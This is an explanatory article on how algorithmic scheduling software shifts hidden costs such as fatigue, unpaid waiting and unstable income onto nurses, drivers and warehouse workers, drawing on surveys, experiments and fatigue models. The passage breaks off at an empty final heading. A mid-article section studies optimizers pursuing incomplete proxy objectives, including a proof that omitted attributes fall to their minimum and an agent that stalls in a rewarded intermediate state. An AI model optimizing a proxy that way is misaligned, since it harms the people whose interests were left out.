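# How algorithmic scheduling shifts hidden costs onto the people who carry out its plans

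## How software turns expected demand into a person's working day

Algorithmic scheduling is the use of software to decide who works, when, on which tasks and how fast. Shops, hospitals, warehouses, bus companies and delivery apps use it. It is a branch of algorithmic management, which *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines as software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates managers' tasks. The scheduler, or planner, may be an optimization program, a set of rules inside a phone app or, in a few recent cases, an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as messaging and calendars.

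In *The 'Humanisation of Work' Principle*, a thesis on EU working-time law, Helme (2025) traces research on fitting work schedules to expected demand back to studies of traffic delays at American toll booths in the 1950s. Cheap data and computing have since made it possible to redraw a schedule whenever expected demand changes. Employers save on labor, and managers spend less time on rotas. Helme also lists possible benefits for workers, such as less favoritism in who gets which shift and automatic checks against the legal limits on working time. Before the software, workers often had to rely on a last-minute rota on a noticeboard.

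But a schedule affects more than the wage bill. Some people end up tired, waiting or with less income, and nobody records these effects. Where they arise depends on how the schedule is made.

### One week's plan, stage by stage

Most scheduling passes through the same five stages, though one program may run several of them together.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Past sales, admissions or passenger counts; season, weather, promotions | Expected customers, patients, parcels or passengers in each period |
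| Staffing requirement | The forecast; a rule for how much one person can handle | The number of people, by skill, for each period |
| Shifts or driver duties | The requirement; rules on length and breaks | Blocks of work with a start and an end, but no names |
| Roster | The shifts or duties; contracts, skills, leave, availability | Named people on shifts over a week or a month |
| Live assignment | The roster; who has turned up; what has changed since | One person's next task, sometimes with a route and a time limit |

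In an invented example with ordinary numbers, a hospital ward's forecast for next week is 24 patients a day. The hospital requires one nurse for six patients by day and one for eight at night, so the ward needs four nurses on the early shift (from 06:00), four on the late shift (from 14:00) and three on the night shift (from 22:00). Each shift lasts eight hours. That makes 11 nurse-shifts a day and 77 a week. A full-time nurse works five shifts a week, so 16 nurses can supply 80. The roster assigns named nurses to the shifts. On the day, the nurse in charge or a program divides the patients among the nurses who have come in.

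Each stage takes the previous stage's output as given, so an error in the forecast passes through to the later stages. Suppose 30 patients arrive on Tuesday instead of the expected 24. Under the hospital's rule, each day shift now needs five nurses, but the roster still has four, so each nurse looks after seven or eight patients. Unless someone finds a fifth nurse, the four on duty make up the difference by working harder.

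Shops forecast far more finely than this. Helme describes software that uses customer-counting sensors, weather forecasts, past sales, promotions and traffic, and says that one vendor, Percolata, plans in 15-minute steps. Finer forecasts contain more peaks and dips, which short shifts can follow but eight-hour shifts cannot. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission, cites Madison Van Oort's study of two American retailers whose system, Kronos, combined staff records with customer traffic and the weather. Van Oort found that the system made short shifts and fluctuating schedules more common.

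### What the planner minimizes

A planner chooses among millions of possible rosters, so it needs a way to rank them. The quantity it minimizes or maximizes is the objective function. For the ward it might be

$$\text{Score} = W + 60Q + 40R$$

where $W$ is the week's wage bill in euros, $Q$ is the number of times a nurse goes from a late shift straight to an early one, and $R$ is the number of requests for a day off that the roster refuses. The solver, the part of the program that does the search, looks for the roster with the lowest score.

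A hard constraint is a rule that every schedule the solver returns must satisfy, such as having at least four nurses on each day shift or never assigning anyone two shifts at once. If no roster satisfies all these rules, the solver returns none, and a manager has to bring in more staff or relax a rule. A soft constraint is a rule that a schedule may break at a penalty, which the planner adds to the objective function. The 60 and the 40 in the formula are penalties of this kind.

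The late-then-early turn shows why it matters whether a rule is a hard constraint or a penalty. A nurse who finishes at 22:00 and starts again at 06:00 has eight hours to get home, sleep and come back. Schedulers call this a quick return, meaning a gap between shifts too short for adequate sleep, commonly under 11 hours. With the penalty at 60, the solver schedules three quick returns (180 points) rather than an agency nurse who would prevent them for an extra €200. If the rule is a hard constraint, the ward pays for the agency nurse. If the term $60Q$ is deleted and no rule replaces it, quick returns add no points, and the solver will use as many as are convenient.

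Whoever sets up the software decides whether it forbids a short night between shifts, penalizes it or ignores it. The mathematics allows employers to count such things. Helme notes that employers define the factors in the calculation, and that one vendor, Rotageek, offers hundreds, including staff preferences and fairness.

Slack is the spare time or staff that lets a plan absorb delays, absence and forecast errors. The ward's 16 nurses give it a slack of three shifts more than it needs. If one nurse is ill all week, the ward loses five shifts and ends up two short, which is awkward but manageable. A ward with 15 nurses could cover the same 77 shifts by working two of them as overtime at time and a half. Its wage bill would equal 78 ordinary shifts instead of 80, so it scores better if only wages count. But it has no slack, and the first absence will mean more overtime or an unfilled shift.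 At a bus depot, slack is the few minutes a driver waits at the end of the line between trips. When the timetable allows too few of them, a traffic jam shortens the driver's break.

### How four kinds of workplace differ

Warehouses, gig platforms, hospitals and transit agencies all turn expected demand into tasks, but the stage of that process that shapes a person's day differs among them.

In a large warehouse, software directs the work task by task. Wood describes studies of Amazon's warehouses in Italy and the United Kingdom, where goods are shelved in no fixed order, so workers cannot find anything without a handheld scanner. The system picks the next item based on where the goods and the other workers are, displays the route, and sets a time for the task, usually around a minute. These workers have rosters too, but the software also sets their pace and records who falls behind.

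Gig platforms, the apps through which drivers and couriers find single jobs, mostly assign work as it comes in rather than through a roster. American ride-hail drivers in a 2015 study cited in Wood's review had 15 seconds to accept a trip. In the United Kingdom, according to another study in the review, Uber drivers had to accept 80% of the trips they received, and the app logged them out for ten minutes if they turned one down. Ride-hail platforms still need spare drivers, since passengers expect a car within minutes. Where a platform pays only for trips, those drivers wait unpaid. Deliveroo and Foodora in Germany still employed dispatchers to watch orders in real time and step in when something went wrong.

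Hospitals put most of their scheduling effort into the roster. A ward cannot close at night or turn patients away when a nurse calls in sick, so it must first ensure cover and then decide who takes the nights, weekends and short gaps.

Transit agencies start from a published timetable, which sets to the minute when drivers are needed. Software links the trips into a day's work for each vehicle, then divides that work into driver duties at places where one driver can take over from another. Each duty must follow rules on driving time and breaks. Passengers travel mainly in the morning and the late afternoon. To serve both peaks with few drivers, a planner can split a duty into two parts, such as 06:00 to 10:00 and 15:00 to 19:00. The driver works eight hours but is away from home for at least thirteen. The labor agreement determines whether the driver is paid for any of the five hours in between.

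### How common the software is

In 2021, Wood wrote that nobody had done large, representative research on algorithmic management. Several surveys have appeared since, with headline figures ranging from 14.5% to 90%. The figures differ because the surveys used different questions and sampled different people.

The highest figures come from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of firms in the United States have at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD counted 15 kinds of tool, including programs that only monitor working time. Software that allocates work schedules is one of four kinds used to instruct workers. At least one of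 those four was present in 69% of firms in the four European countries and 25% in Japan, so scheduling software can be no more common than that. The upper limit for the United States is about 90%, which is too high to show much about how common scheduling software is there.

Workers report lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all 27 EU member states in 2024 and 2025, according to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). The full report, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025), says the survey asked workers whether a digital device automatically allocates their rosters or shift hours with little or no human input. Twenty-four percent said yes, and 21% said the same of their tasks. In an earlier survey, from 2022, the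 figure for shifts was a little over 10% in Germany and almost 20% in Spain. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that automatic direction of work is most frequent in transport and also high in health and manufacturing.

The 24% figure comes closest to measuring how many people work schedules made by software. It is still uncertain, because a worker who reads next week's shifts on a phone may not know whether a program or a manager chose them, and could err in either direction.

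The newest employer figures come from an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll, which found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, most commonly for customer service. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 30% of these users, or roughly one company in eight overall, apply the tools to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) adds that 90% of companies say people take the decisions, and that only 2% of decisions are fully automatic. Those answers fit a common arrangement in which software drafts the roster and a manager approves it, but they don't show how often the manager changes the draft.

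Other surveys widen the range further. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites one survey in which algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms use it. The first figure comes from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) draws on the same survey and measures performance monitoring and task allocation as well as scheduling, so 42.3% is not the share of workers with software-made rosters. For the EU, about a quarter of workers is a fair working estimate. No equally direct figure exists for the United States, but the OECD's results suggest that the share is higher there.

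### What a hidden cost is

A hidden cost is a burden that the plan places on someone but that appears in neither the objective function nor the employer's accounts. The quick return is a hidden cost on a ward whose formula lacks the term $60Q$, because the wage bill is the same whether the nurse slept for eight hours or five.

Of the hidden costs, fatigue and injury most easily harm other people too, since a tired nurse has patients and a tired driver has passengers. Another is unpaid time. Helme reports that Uber divides a driver's time into waiting for a request, driving to the passenger, and carrying the passenger, and that much of the dispute over pay concerns the first two. A third is unstable income. A shop worker on €14 an hour whose hours follow the forecast may earn €420 in a 30-hour week and €252 in the next, when the forecast supports only 18 hours. This matches the shop's labor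 to its sales, but the worker still owes the same rent. The last is the effort of repairing the plan, as when the nurse in charge spends an hour on the phone looking for cover, or a driver skips a break to get the bus back on time. This work is especially hard to see because, when it succeeds, the records show that the plan worked.

In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who use algorithmic management tools had observed inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

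A cost of a schedule is hidden when no one records it, whether or not the worker agreed to it. A nurse who chooses permanent nights for a higher wage may sleep badly, but that cost isn't hidden, because the premium is in the wage bill, the planner weighs it, and both sides know the terms. A bus driver may receive full pay for the middle of a split duty but have had no other duty to choose from. That cost is recorded too, and the driver's complaint is about consent. A courier may be content to wait unpaid between orders, but no one records the waiting, so it is still a hidden cost.

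Some costs are only partly hidden. An injury may appear in the employer's accounts months later as sick pay or a higher insurance premium, usually in a budget that the planner does not draw on, but the worker's pain and lost earnings do not appear in any account. A night premium may also cover only part of the cost. If it is a flat sum per night, the employer pays the same premium for a nurse's fourth night in a row as for the first, regardless of any extra tiredness the nurse has built up by then.

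## Why a scheduler moves costs to what it does not count

Ten people each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total, but next week's forecast calls for 440. Their employer can cover the missing 40 hours with overtime at $45 an hour, for $1,800, or hire an eleventh worker at $50 an hour including benefits, for $2,000. The new worker costs more because the employer pays for benefits such as health insurance for each person hired, whereas overtime adds only wages.

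A solver that minimizes this bill picks overtime. Giving each of the ten people four extra hours costs $1,800, and so does giving two people 20 extra hours each. Both plans have the same score, so the solver may return either one.

Which plan the scheduler returns can depend on how it searches. Suppose the only other rule is a limit of 20 overtime hours per person. The simplex method, a standard technique for such problems, compares only the corners of the region of permitted plans. At every corner, two people work 20 extra hours and eight work none, so the simplex method cannot return the plan in which each person works four, although other methods can.

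Now suppose overtime also has a hidden cost to each worker, in lost sleep, strain and missed time at home, equal to $2 times the square of their overtime hours.

| Plan | Cost to the employer | Assumed hidden cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 extra hours for each of ten people | $1,800 | $320 | $2,120 |
| 20 extra hours for each of two people | $1,800 | $1,600 | $3,400 |
| An eleventh worker | $2,000 | none | $2,000 |

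Hiring is now the cheapest plan. Loading the overtime onto two people saves the employer $200 and costs those two $1,600 between them.

The cost curve is illustrative, and neither the $2 nor the square comes from a study. The curve reflects the idea, broadly supported by research on fatigue, that each extra hour costs a person more than the last (here $2 for the first hour and $78 for the twentieth). If the $2 were replaced by a figure below $1.25, the cheapest plan would instead be to spread overtime across all ten people, and counting the hidden cost would determine only who works the extra hours.

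Overtime pay covers more of the hidden cost when more people share the overtime. If the $45 is time and a half on a $30 wage, the premium is $15 an hour. When ten people share the overtime, the assumed hidden cost averages $8 per overtime hour, which the premium more than covers. When two people share it, the average is $40, which is $25 more than the premium.

### What happens to a quantity the planner leaves out

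When two plans differ only in something the score omits, as with the two ways of sharing the overtime, the solver's choice between them depends on details of the software. When a plan scores slightly better because it makes the omitted thing worse, as overtime does compared with hiring, the solver chooses that plan, whether the damage is worth $5 or $5,000. A more powerful search finds more savings of this kind.

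Some designers include workers' burdens in the objective function. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) describes a planner with two objectives. The first is the shortage of cover, and the second combines uneven workloads, overtime, nights and staff preferences with the robots' energy use and charging. A manager sets the tolerable shortage, and the solver looks for the lightest burden within that limit, so nobody has to assign relative weights to shortage and night shifts. Someone must still set the weights within the second objective, such as how much a nurse's overtime counts relative to a robot's energy use.

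Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave things out. They describe the state of the world, $s$, by $L$ attributes, and a person is better off the higher each of them is. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states are possible. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, once the limit binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum, $b_k$. The person gives a machine an incomplete objective, called a proxy, that mentions only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those rises. The machine then pushes the proxy as high as it will go. If the process settles at a state $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits ends at its minimum:

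$$s^*_k = b_k$$

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the machine had not yet maximized it.

This may be harmless, since some attributes matter little. But a further theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person below any given level of well-being. First, for any level of well-being, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Apart from some technical conditions, it is enough for returns to diminish until a further unit of an attribute is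 worth almost nothing relative to the room it takes up.

Optimizing a proxy can improve things before it makes them worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total well-being rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. New scheduling software could likewise bring an employer real benefits in its first months and cause problems later.

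In scheduling, the model's attributes might be low labor cost, full cover, rest, an even share of overtime and early notice of shifts, with only cost and cover in the proxy. The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum does not depend on the well-being of the person who sets the goal, so it applies even if the employer does not care about rest. But in the model, that person is also harmed by what the goal omits, and so has a reason to correct it. An employer has less reason to do so when the harm falls on its workers.

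The assumption that every attribute competes for the same room is only partly true. Reducing total overtime costs $200 in the example, but sharing it evenly costs nothing, so the theorem does not imply that a solver will concentrate it. A solver can concentrate overtime because even and uneven splits get the same score. Even a tiny penalty on the square of each person's overtime would break the tie in favor of the even split.

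Laws and contracts also set a minimum for workers' rest, like the 20-hour limit in the example, so well-being can't fall indefinitely. Rest will probably drift toward that minimum, and how bad that is depends on where the minimum is set.

A schedule is also not always fully optimized, because the solver may run out of time or a manager may edit the result. Some counted quantities stop improving the score once a requirement is met, so a fifth nurse adds nothing on a shift that requires four. But a lower wage bill always improves the score, so the pressure on rest remains.

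Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two solutions. One is to make the machine leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The other is to let the person revise the proxy often, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. In the model, the second solution works if the machine wastes nothing and the world changes slowly enough between revisions. A manager could revise a scheduler's objective function every week, but the person in the model sees the whole state of the world before each revision. A manager who sees only a wage report cannot know that two people are worn out.

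Adding a term to a scheduler's objective does not help if the term rewards the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward gives an intermediate state one-twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Because reaching the goal sends the machine back to a long stretch without reward, it does best under this proxy by staying in the intermediate state. A scheduler rewarded for filling shifts rather than for treating patients well can make the same error, since a nurse working a sixth night in a row still fills the shift.

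### When a thin schedule keeps people away

We have assumed so far that everyone on the schedule comes to work. But scheduling few people for a shift may itself cause some of them to be absent, and a planner that treats absence as a fixed rate will not account for this, even if it counts only money.

In *Nursevendor Problem*, Green, Savin and Savva (2013) looked for this effect in the emergency department of a large New York City hospital. Their data covered 607 day and night shifts over ten months in 2008 and 2009, with about 11 nurses scheduled on each. Nurses knew in advance how many colleagues would be on the same shift. After adjusting for the day, the week, holidays and the workload on recent shifts, the researchers found that nurses were more often absent when fewer of them were scheduled relative to the usual number of patients. Scheduling one extra nurse was associated with a fall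 in the absence rate from 7.34% to 6.78%.

That is a small change, but it applies to everyone on the shift. About 10.2 nurses come to work when 11 are scheduled, and about 11.2 when 12 are. Scheduling one more nurse therefore adds almost exactly one nurse to the shift, compared with 0.93 if the absence rate had stayed the same.

A planner that ignores this effect may never discover the mistake. Suppose it assumes 7% absence and sets staffing accordingly, but the schedule is thin and 8% stay away. The planner updates its assumption to 8% and recalculates. If the assumed and observed rates eventually match, the records appear to confirm the assumption, although a fuller schedule would have produced less absence. Green and colleagues prove that ignoring the feedback leads to too few nurses when adding a nurse reduces the expected number absent, not just the rate. At this hospital's average staffing,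 that number is about 0.8 with either 11 or 12 nurses.

The cost to the employer is therefore modest. With figures close to those of this hospital, which paid absent nurses in full, ignoring the feedback raised staffing costs by 2% to 3% at worst. With no pay for absent nurses, the worst case fell below 1%, so an employer that leaves its staff to bear the cost of absence has less financial reason to notice the problem.

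The evidence comes from one department and is not strong. The link is significant at the 5% or 10% level in three of the study's four statistical models and narrowly misses significance in the fourth. The data did not record which nurses were absent. But reverse causation is unlikely, because the nurse manager did not consider absence when setting staffing.

Wang and Gupta (2011), in *Absenteeism and Nurse Staffing*, tested whether expected workload predicts absence on five inpatient units in two hospitals in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. They tried several measures of workload and found no consistent link. A nurse's past absence record did predict absence, and the published version, *Nurse Absenteeism and Staffing Strategies for Hospital Inpatient Units*, stresses these differences between individuals. Wang and Gupta suggest that emergency departments may be unusually stressful, and point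 out that the patients in their own study stayed for days rather than hours.

Larger and more recent data support a related effect, in which sickness follows understaffing. *Nurse Staffing Configurations and Nurse Absence Due to Sickness* (Dall’Ora, Meredith and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of 18,674 nursing staff on 116 hospital units in England. When registered nurse staffing had been 10 percentage points further below its usual level over the previous week, support staff had 2% higher odds of going off sick. Among registered nurses, only those working full time showed a link, and it was slight. *Associations between adverse working hours and nurses’ sickness absence* (Emmanuel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) found more sickness absence after short rests between shifts.

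Together, these studies suggest that the feedback is plausible but small, and it may be absent on many wards. Any absences it causes still cost money. *Nurse staffing configurations and sickness absence in English intensive care units* estimates that an average episode of sickness absence costs £2,000 in temporary staffing and lost productivity, and that sickness absence among nursing staff in England's National Health Service costs over £443 million a year. The employer pays these costs, but a planner that minimizes rostered wages does not count them. *Nurse Staffing under Absenteeism* (2019) includes the feedback in its staffing model by making the number of nurses who turn up depend partly on how many the hospital schedules.

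### Managers and budgets without software

Human schedulers overload people too, and tight budgets leave them little choice. If that is the whole explanation, replacing the software would change nothing.

The case of the New York emergency department supports this objection. A manager, not a program, decided the staffing there without accounting for absence, and managers at other hospitals told Green and colleagues that they did not track it either. The department's budget allowed overtime and agency nurses to cover for absent colleagues but not for routine staffing, so the manager could pay for extra nurses once a shift was short but could not schedule them in advance. A program under the same budget would have faced the same rule.

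In the ten-worker example, a budget of $1,900 would rule out the eleventh worker no matter who made the schedule. That would explain why there is overtime, but not why the same two people work it. The employer pays $1,800 for either split of the overtime, but the assumed hidden cost is $1,280 higher when two people work all of it.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied a randomized experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that covered 95 legal analysts and 1,405 cases against companies. Managers had often given the analysts uneven workloads. In the experiment, an algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts based on each case's complexity, deadlines and expected days of work, while managers assigned cases to the other 39.

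The algorithm's designers wanted to even out workloads, and Ferreira and Cermeño León report that it did, though the number of cases per analyst varied almost as much as under the managers. But analysts given lists by the algorithm finished about 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time than those given lists by managers, who finished 40% on time. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and is not significant without statistical controls. The managers also had fewer people to assign than usual, which may have helped them choose well.

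Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the drop to things managers knew that were not in the data, such as how well an analyst writes and who is reliable under time pressure. The designers built even workloads into the algorithm but could not include the match between people and cases, which, if this explanation is right, got worse. That would fit the general argument in an unexpected way, because here the employer bore the omitted cost. Suggested completion dates, which did not change who got which case, raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned.

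So software did not create the problem, and it can do better than managers on whatever its designers include, but it makes omissions matter more. A manager filling a roster by hand has time to try only a few versions, and may remember that a nurse looked exhausted on Sunday. A solver tries far more versions, keeps the cheapest, and repeats the same omission every week at every site. The Peruvian experiment measured finished cases rather than hours or fatigue, so it cannot show how much this difference matters for workers' health.

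### Why workers may see the software as fairer

Workers do not always want the human scheduler back. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Pickers there collect products from shelves according to a list. Some lists involve heavier items or more walking, and pickers worry about who gets those lists when a manager assigns them, as Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains.

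Half of the 50 pickers scanned a barcode and received their lists from a machine. The other half received theirs from a person who, according to the Olin Blog (2021), secretly followed the same algorithm, so the groups differed only in whether a machine or a person seemed to assign the work. Pickers who dealt with the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. Bai and colleagues found similar results in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers, and U.S. participants in online versions also judged the algorithm fairer.

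The researchers caution in UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* that fifty people is a small sample. The gains were largest among pickers who cared most about fairness, which suggests that the effect depends on how much workers suspect favoritism. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) summarizes conflicting findings from other research. In some studies, productivity rises under AI management when workers value its consistency, especially if they expect a human manager to be biased. Other studies find that people miss respect and empathy.

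The warehouse results are good evidence that workers can prefer algorithmic assignment, and that this preference can affect how they work. They do not show whether software assigns a lighter or more even load, because the same rule produced both groups' lists. The pickers earned an hourly wage, so those who dealt with the machine did about a sixth more work per hour for the same pay. Asking pickers about fairness also would not reveal lists that were too heavy for everyone.

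## How working hours become fatigue and injury

Two nurses can work the same 40 hours for the same pay, and one can end the week much more tired. Hospital software often does not account for this difference. Rostering systems in the United Kingdom, India and Hong Kong deal mainly with staffing needs and operational rules, and do not explicitly include fatigue, sleep or the body clock, according to *Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026).

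Fatigue is exhaustion that comes from long work, too little recovery or work at the wrong time of day, and it worsens performance. Sleepiness is a narrower term for the tendency to fall asleep. *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* (Hu, Ding and Shen, 2026) separates the two. Some of the disagreement in this field arises because some researchers measure fatigue and others measure sleepiness.

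### What a shift does to sleep and alertness

Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* that sleepiness depends mainly on the need for sleep and the body clock. The need for sleep grows with time awake, and it starts from a higher level if the last sleep was short or poor. The body clock makes people more alert at some hours than at others, and least alert at around 03:00 to 05:00. Hours of demanding work may add to both effects.

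A nurse on nights has to work through that low point and then sleep in the daytime, when the body clock favors being awake, so the sleep is usually short. Over several nights the lost sleep can build up into a sleep debt, and the nurse needs time off to recover.

Vieten and colleagues pooled 48 studies in which people rated their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Compared with day shifts, ratings were higher on night shifts and lower on afternoon shifts. They rose with each hour of a night shift but followed no consistent pattern during day shifts. Ratings were highest on the first night and fell over the following ones. A likely reason is that people have been awake longer on the first night. A nurse who gets up at 08:00 and works a first night from 22:00 to 06:00 has been awake for 22 hours by the end, unless they nap. Before the second night, the nurse has slept during the day.

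### How a fatigue model works

A fatigue model predicts alertness or accident risk from sleep and working hours. Many such models build on the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. Its inputs are the times at which a person falls asleep and wakes up. From these it calculates sleep pressure, $S$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple version, pressure rises while the person is awake and falls during sleep:

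$$\text{Awake: } S(t) = 1 - (1 - S_0)\,e^{-t/18.2}$$

$$\text{Asleep: } S(t) = S_0\,e^{-t/4.2}$$

Here $t$ is the number of hours since the person woke up or fell asleep, and $S_0$ is the pressure at that moment. The constants 18.2 and 4.2 are commonly used values, in hours. Because 4.2 is much smaller than 18.2, a night's sleep can clear the pressure built up over a whole day.

The body clock enters as a threshold, $U$, that changes with the hour of the day, $h$:

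$$U(h) = u + a\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(h-16)}{24}\right)$$

The threshold $U$ has an average level $u$ and a daily swing of size $a$. In this version, it is highest at 16:00 and lowest at 04:00. When the pressure $S$ rises above $U$, a person who is free to sleep will normally do so. Kim and colleagues define fatigue duration as the number of hours in which $S$ is above $U$ but work or other demands prevent sleep.

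Two nurses work on the ward from the earlier example, where early shifts run from 06:00 to 14:00 and late shifts from 14:00 to 22:00. One works three early shifts and then two late ones. The other works the two late shifts first, so she has a quick return before her first early shift. *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns* (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gives typical sleep as 5.5 to 6.5 hours in a quick return and 7 to 8 hours otherwise. The calculation below uses 5.5 and 7.5 hours.

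| | Early shifts first | Late shifts first |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in the week | 40 | 40 |
| Time off at the change of shift | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Sleep before an early shift | 7.5 hours | 5.5 hours, after the quick return |
| Sleep pressure on waking at 05:00 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Sleep pressure at 14:00 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

After the quick return, the second nurse wakes with the sleep pressure that the first nurse reaches after about 75 minutes awake, and stays that far ahead for the rest of the day. The difference is modest, and one full night's sleep removes nearly all of it. Both results partly reflect a weakness of the simple equations, in which pressure falls so fast during sleep that a sleep debt cannot build up over weeks. The figures for $S$ also leave out the body clock. If the second nurse usually sleeps until 08:00 after a late shift, they are getting up three hours earlier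 than on the previous days.

### What 273 nurses' sleep showed

Kim and colleagues applied an adapted version of the model to 273 nurses at three Korean hospitals. The nurses rotated among day shifts (07:00 to 15:00), evening shifts (15:00 to 23:00) and night shifts (23:00 to 07:00), and wore Fitbit activity trackers for 14 days. They slept an average of 7.2 hours after evening shifts, 5.4 hours after day shifts and 5.0 hours after night shifts. Based on these sleep times, the model estimated that they were fatigued for 51% of their working time on night shifts, 36% on day shifts and 3% on evening shifts.

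The researchers then simulated sequences of three shifts totaling 24 hours of work and looked for the bedtimes that would keep fatigue lowest in each sequence.

| Sequence | Predicted sleep (hours) | Predicted fatigue (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Day, day, day | 26.55 | 0.37 |
| Evening, evening, evening | 26.12 | 0.70 |
| Day, day, evening | 26.51 | 1.55 |
| Day, evening, day | 26.27 | 1.60 |
| Evening, day, day | 24.58 | 7.49 |
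| Night, night, night | 19.18 | 25.01 |

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two day shifts and one evening shift produce between 1.55 and 7.49 hours of fatigue, depending only on their order. They attribute the highest figure to the quick return from evening to day shift. That explanation is incomplete, because the sequence day, evening, day also contains a quick return and scores only 1.60. The bedtimes they suggest for the worst of the three orders are also unworkable, since the nurse would sleep until 08:00, an hour after the day shift starts. The simulation is therefore better evidence that order matters than of how much fatigue a quick return adds.

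Three nights in a row are by far the worst sequence, with fatigue affecting 25 of the full 72 hours, or 34.7%. The article describes this percentage as a share of working time, but the nurse works less than 25 hours in three nights.

All of these fatigue figures come from the model. Kim and colleagues call it validated, but they did not compare its output with the nurses' reaction times, errors or reports of tiredness. The sleep data are imperfect too. In a study they cite, an earlier Fitbit correctly identified 96% of sleep but only 61% of time awake, so it can record lying awake as sleep. Kim and colleagues also used only the longest sleep after each shift, which leaves out naps. A better test of a fatigue model is whether injuries and errors happen when it predicts them.

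### Injuries and errors on long shifts

In *How to schedule night shift work* (Garde, Begtrup and colleagues, 2020), 15 shift-work researchers collected the evidence on injuries. The table shows results they report from a 2017 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues. A risk of 1.5 is 50% higher than the comparison group's, and the last column gives the range in which the true figure plausibly lies.

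| Shift | Compared with | Relative injury risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 8 hours | 1.06 | 0.69–1.63 |
| 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.54 | 1.30–1.83 |
| 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.77 | 1.50–2.07 |
| Over 12 hours | 8 hours | 2.73 | 2.02–3.69 |
| Second night in a row | First night | 1.05 | 0.92–1.21 |
| Third night in a row | First night | 1.16 | 0.96–1.40 |
| Fourth night in a row | First night | 1.36 | 1.14–1.62 |

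The increases on the second and third nights could be due to chance, but the increase on the fourth is clear. Yet people rate themselves as less sleepy over the same nights. Perhaps sleep debt keeps growing while workers get used to feeling tired. However, the two meta-analyses cover different workers, so individual workers may not show both trends. Either way, extending a run of night shifts because staff say they feel fine would be risky.

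*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues, 2020) compared what about 18,700 Finnish hospital employees had worked around the day of an injury with what the same people had worked around other days. Comparing people with themselves rules out the effect of any stable differences between those who work long shifts and those who don't, such as how well they generally sleep. The odds of injury were 23% higher on shifts of 12 hours or more, and 33% higher on a shift that came the day after a night shift. The odds were not higher on night shifts themselves.

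That last result does not fit a model that ranks night shifts as by far the most tiring. Staff may do fewer hazardous tasks at night, or the effects of a night shift may appear a day later. *Hospital unit working conditions and risk for employee injury* also found a delayed effect at a children's hospital, where the odds of injury rose the day after shifts longer than 13 hours.

Patients are at risk as well. *Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off* (Kysnes, Harris and colleagues, 2026) matched a Norwegian hospital's payroll records for 2020 with a survey of 1,195 health workers. For each additional shift of 12 hours or more during the year, workers reported 20% more accidents in which they harmed themselves and 21% more in which they harmed patients or other people. Such shifts were rare, averaging 0.6 per person per year. They may also fall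 on days when the ward is short of staff, and short staffing could cause accidents even without fatigue.

In this survey, night shifts were linked to dozing off but not to accidents. A quarter of the workers had dozed off at work in the past month, and 11% had dozed off while driving to or from work in the past year. A crash on the way home would not appear in the ward's injury figures.

Garde and colleagues recommend no more than three night shifts in a row, at least 11 hours between shifts, and shifts no longer than nine hours, though they say the supporting evidence is limited.

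### What happens with fewer quick returns

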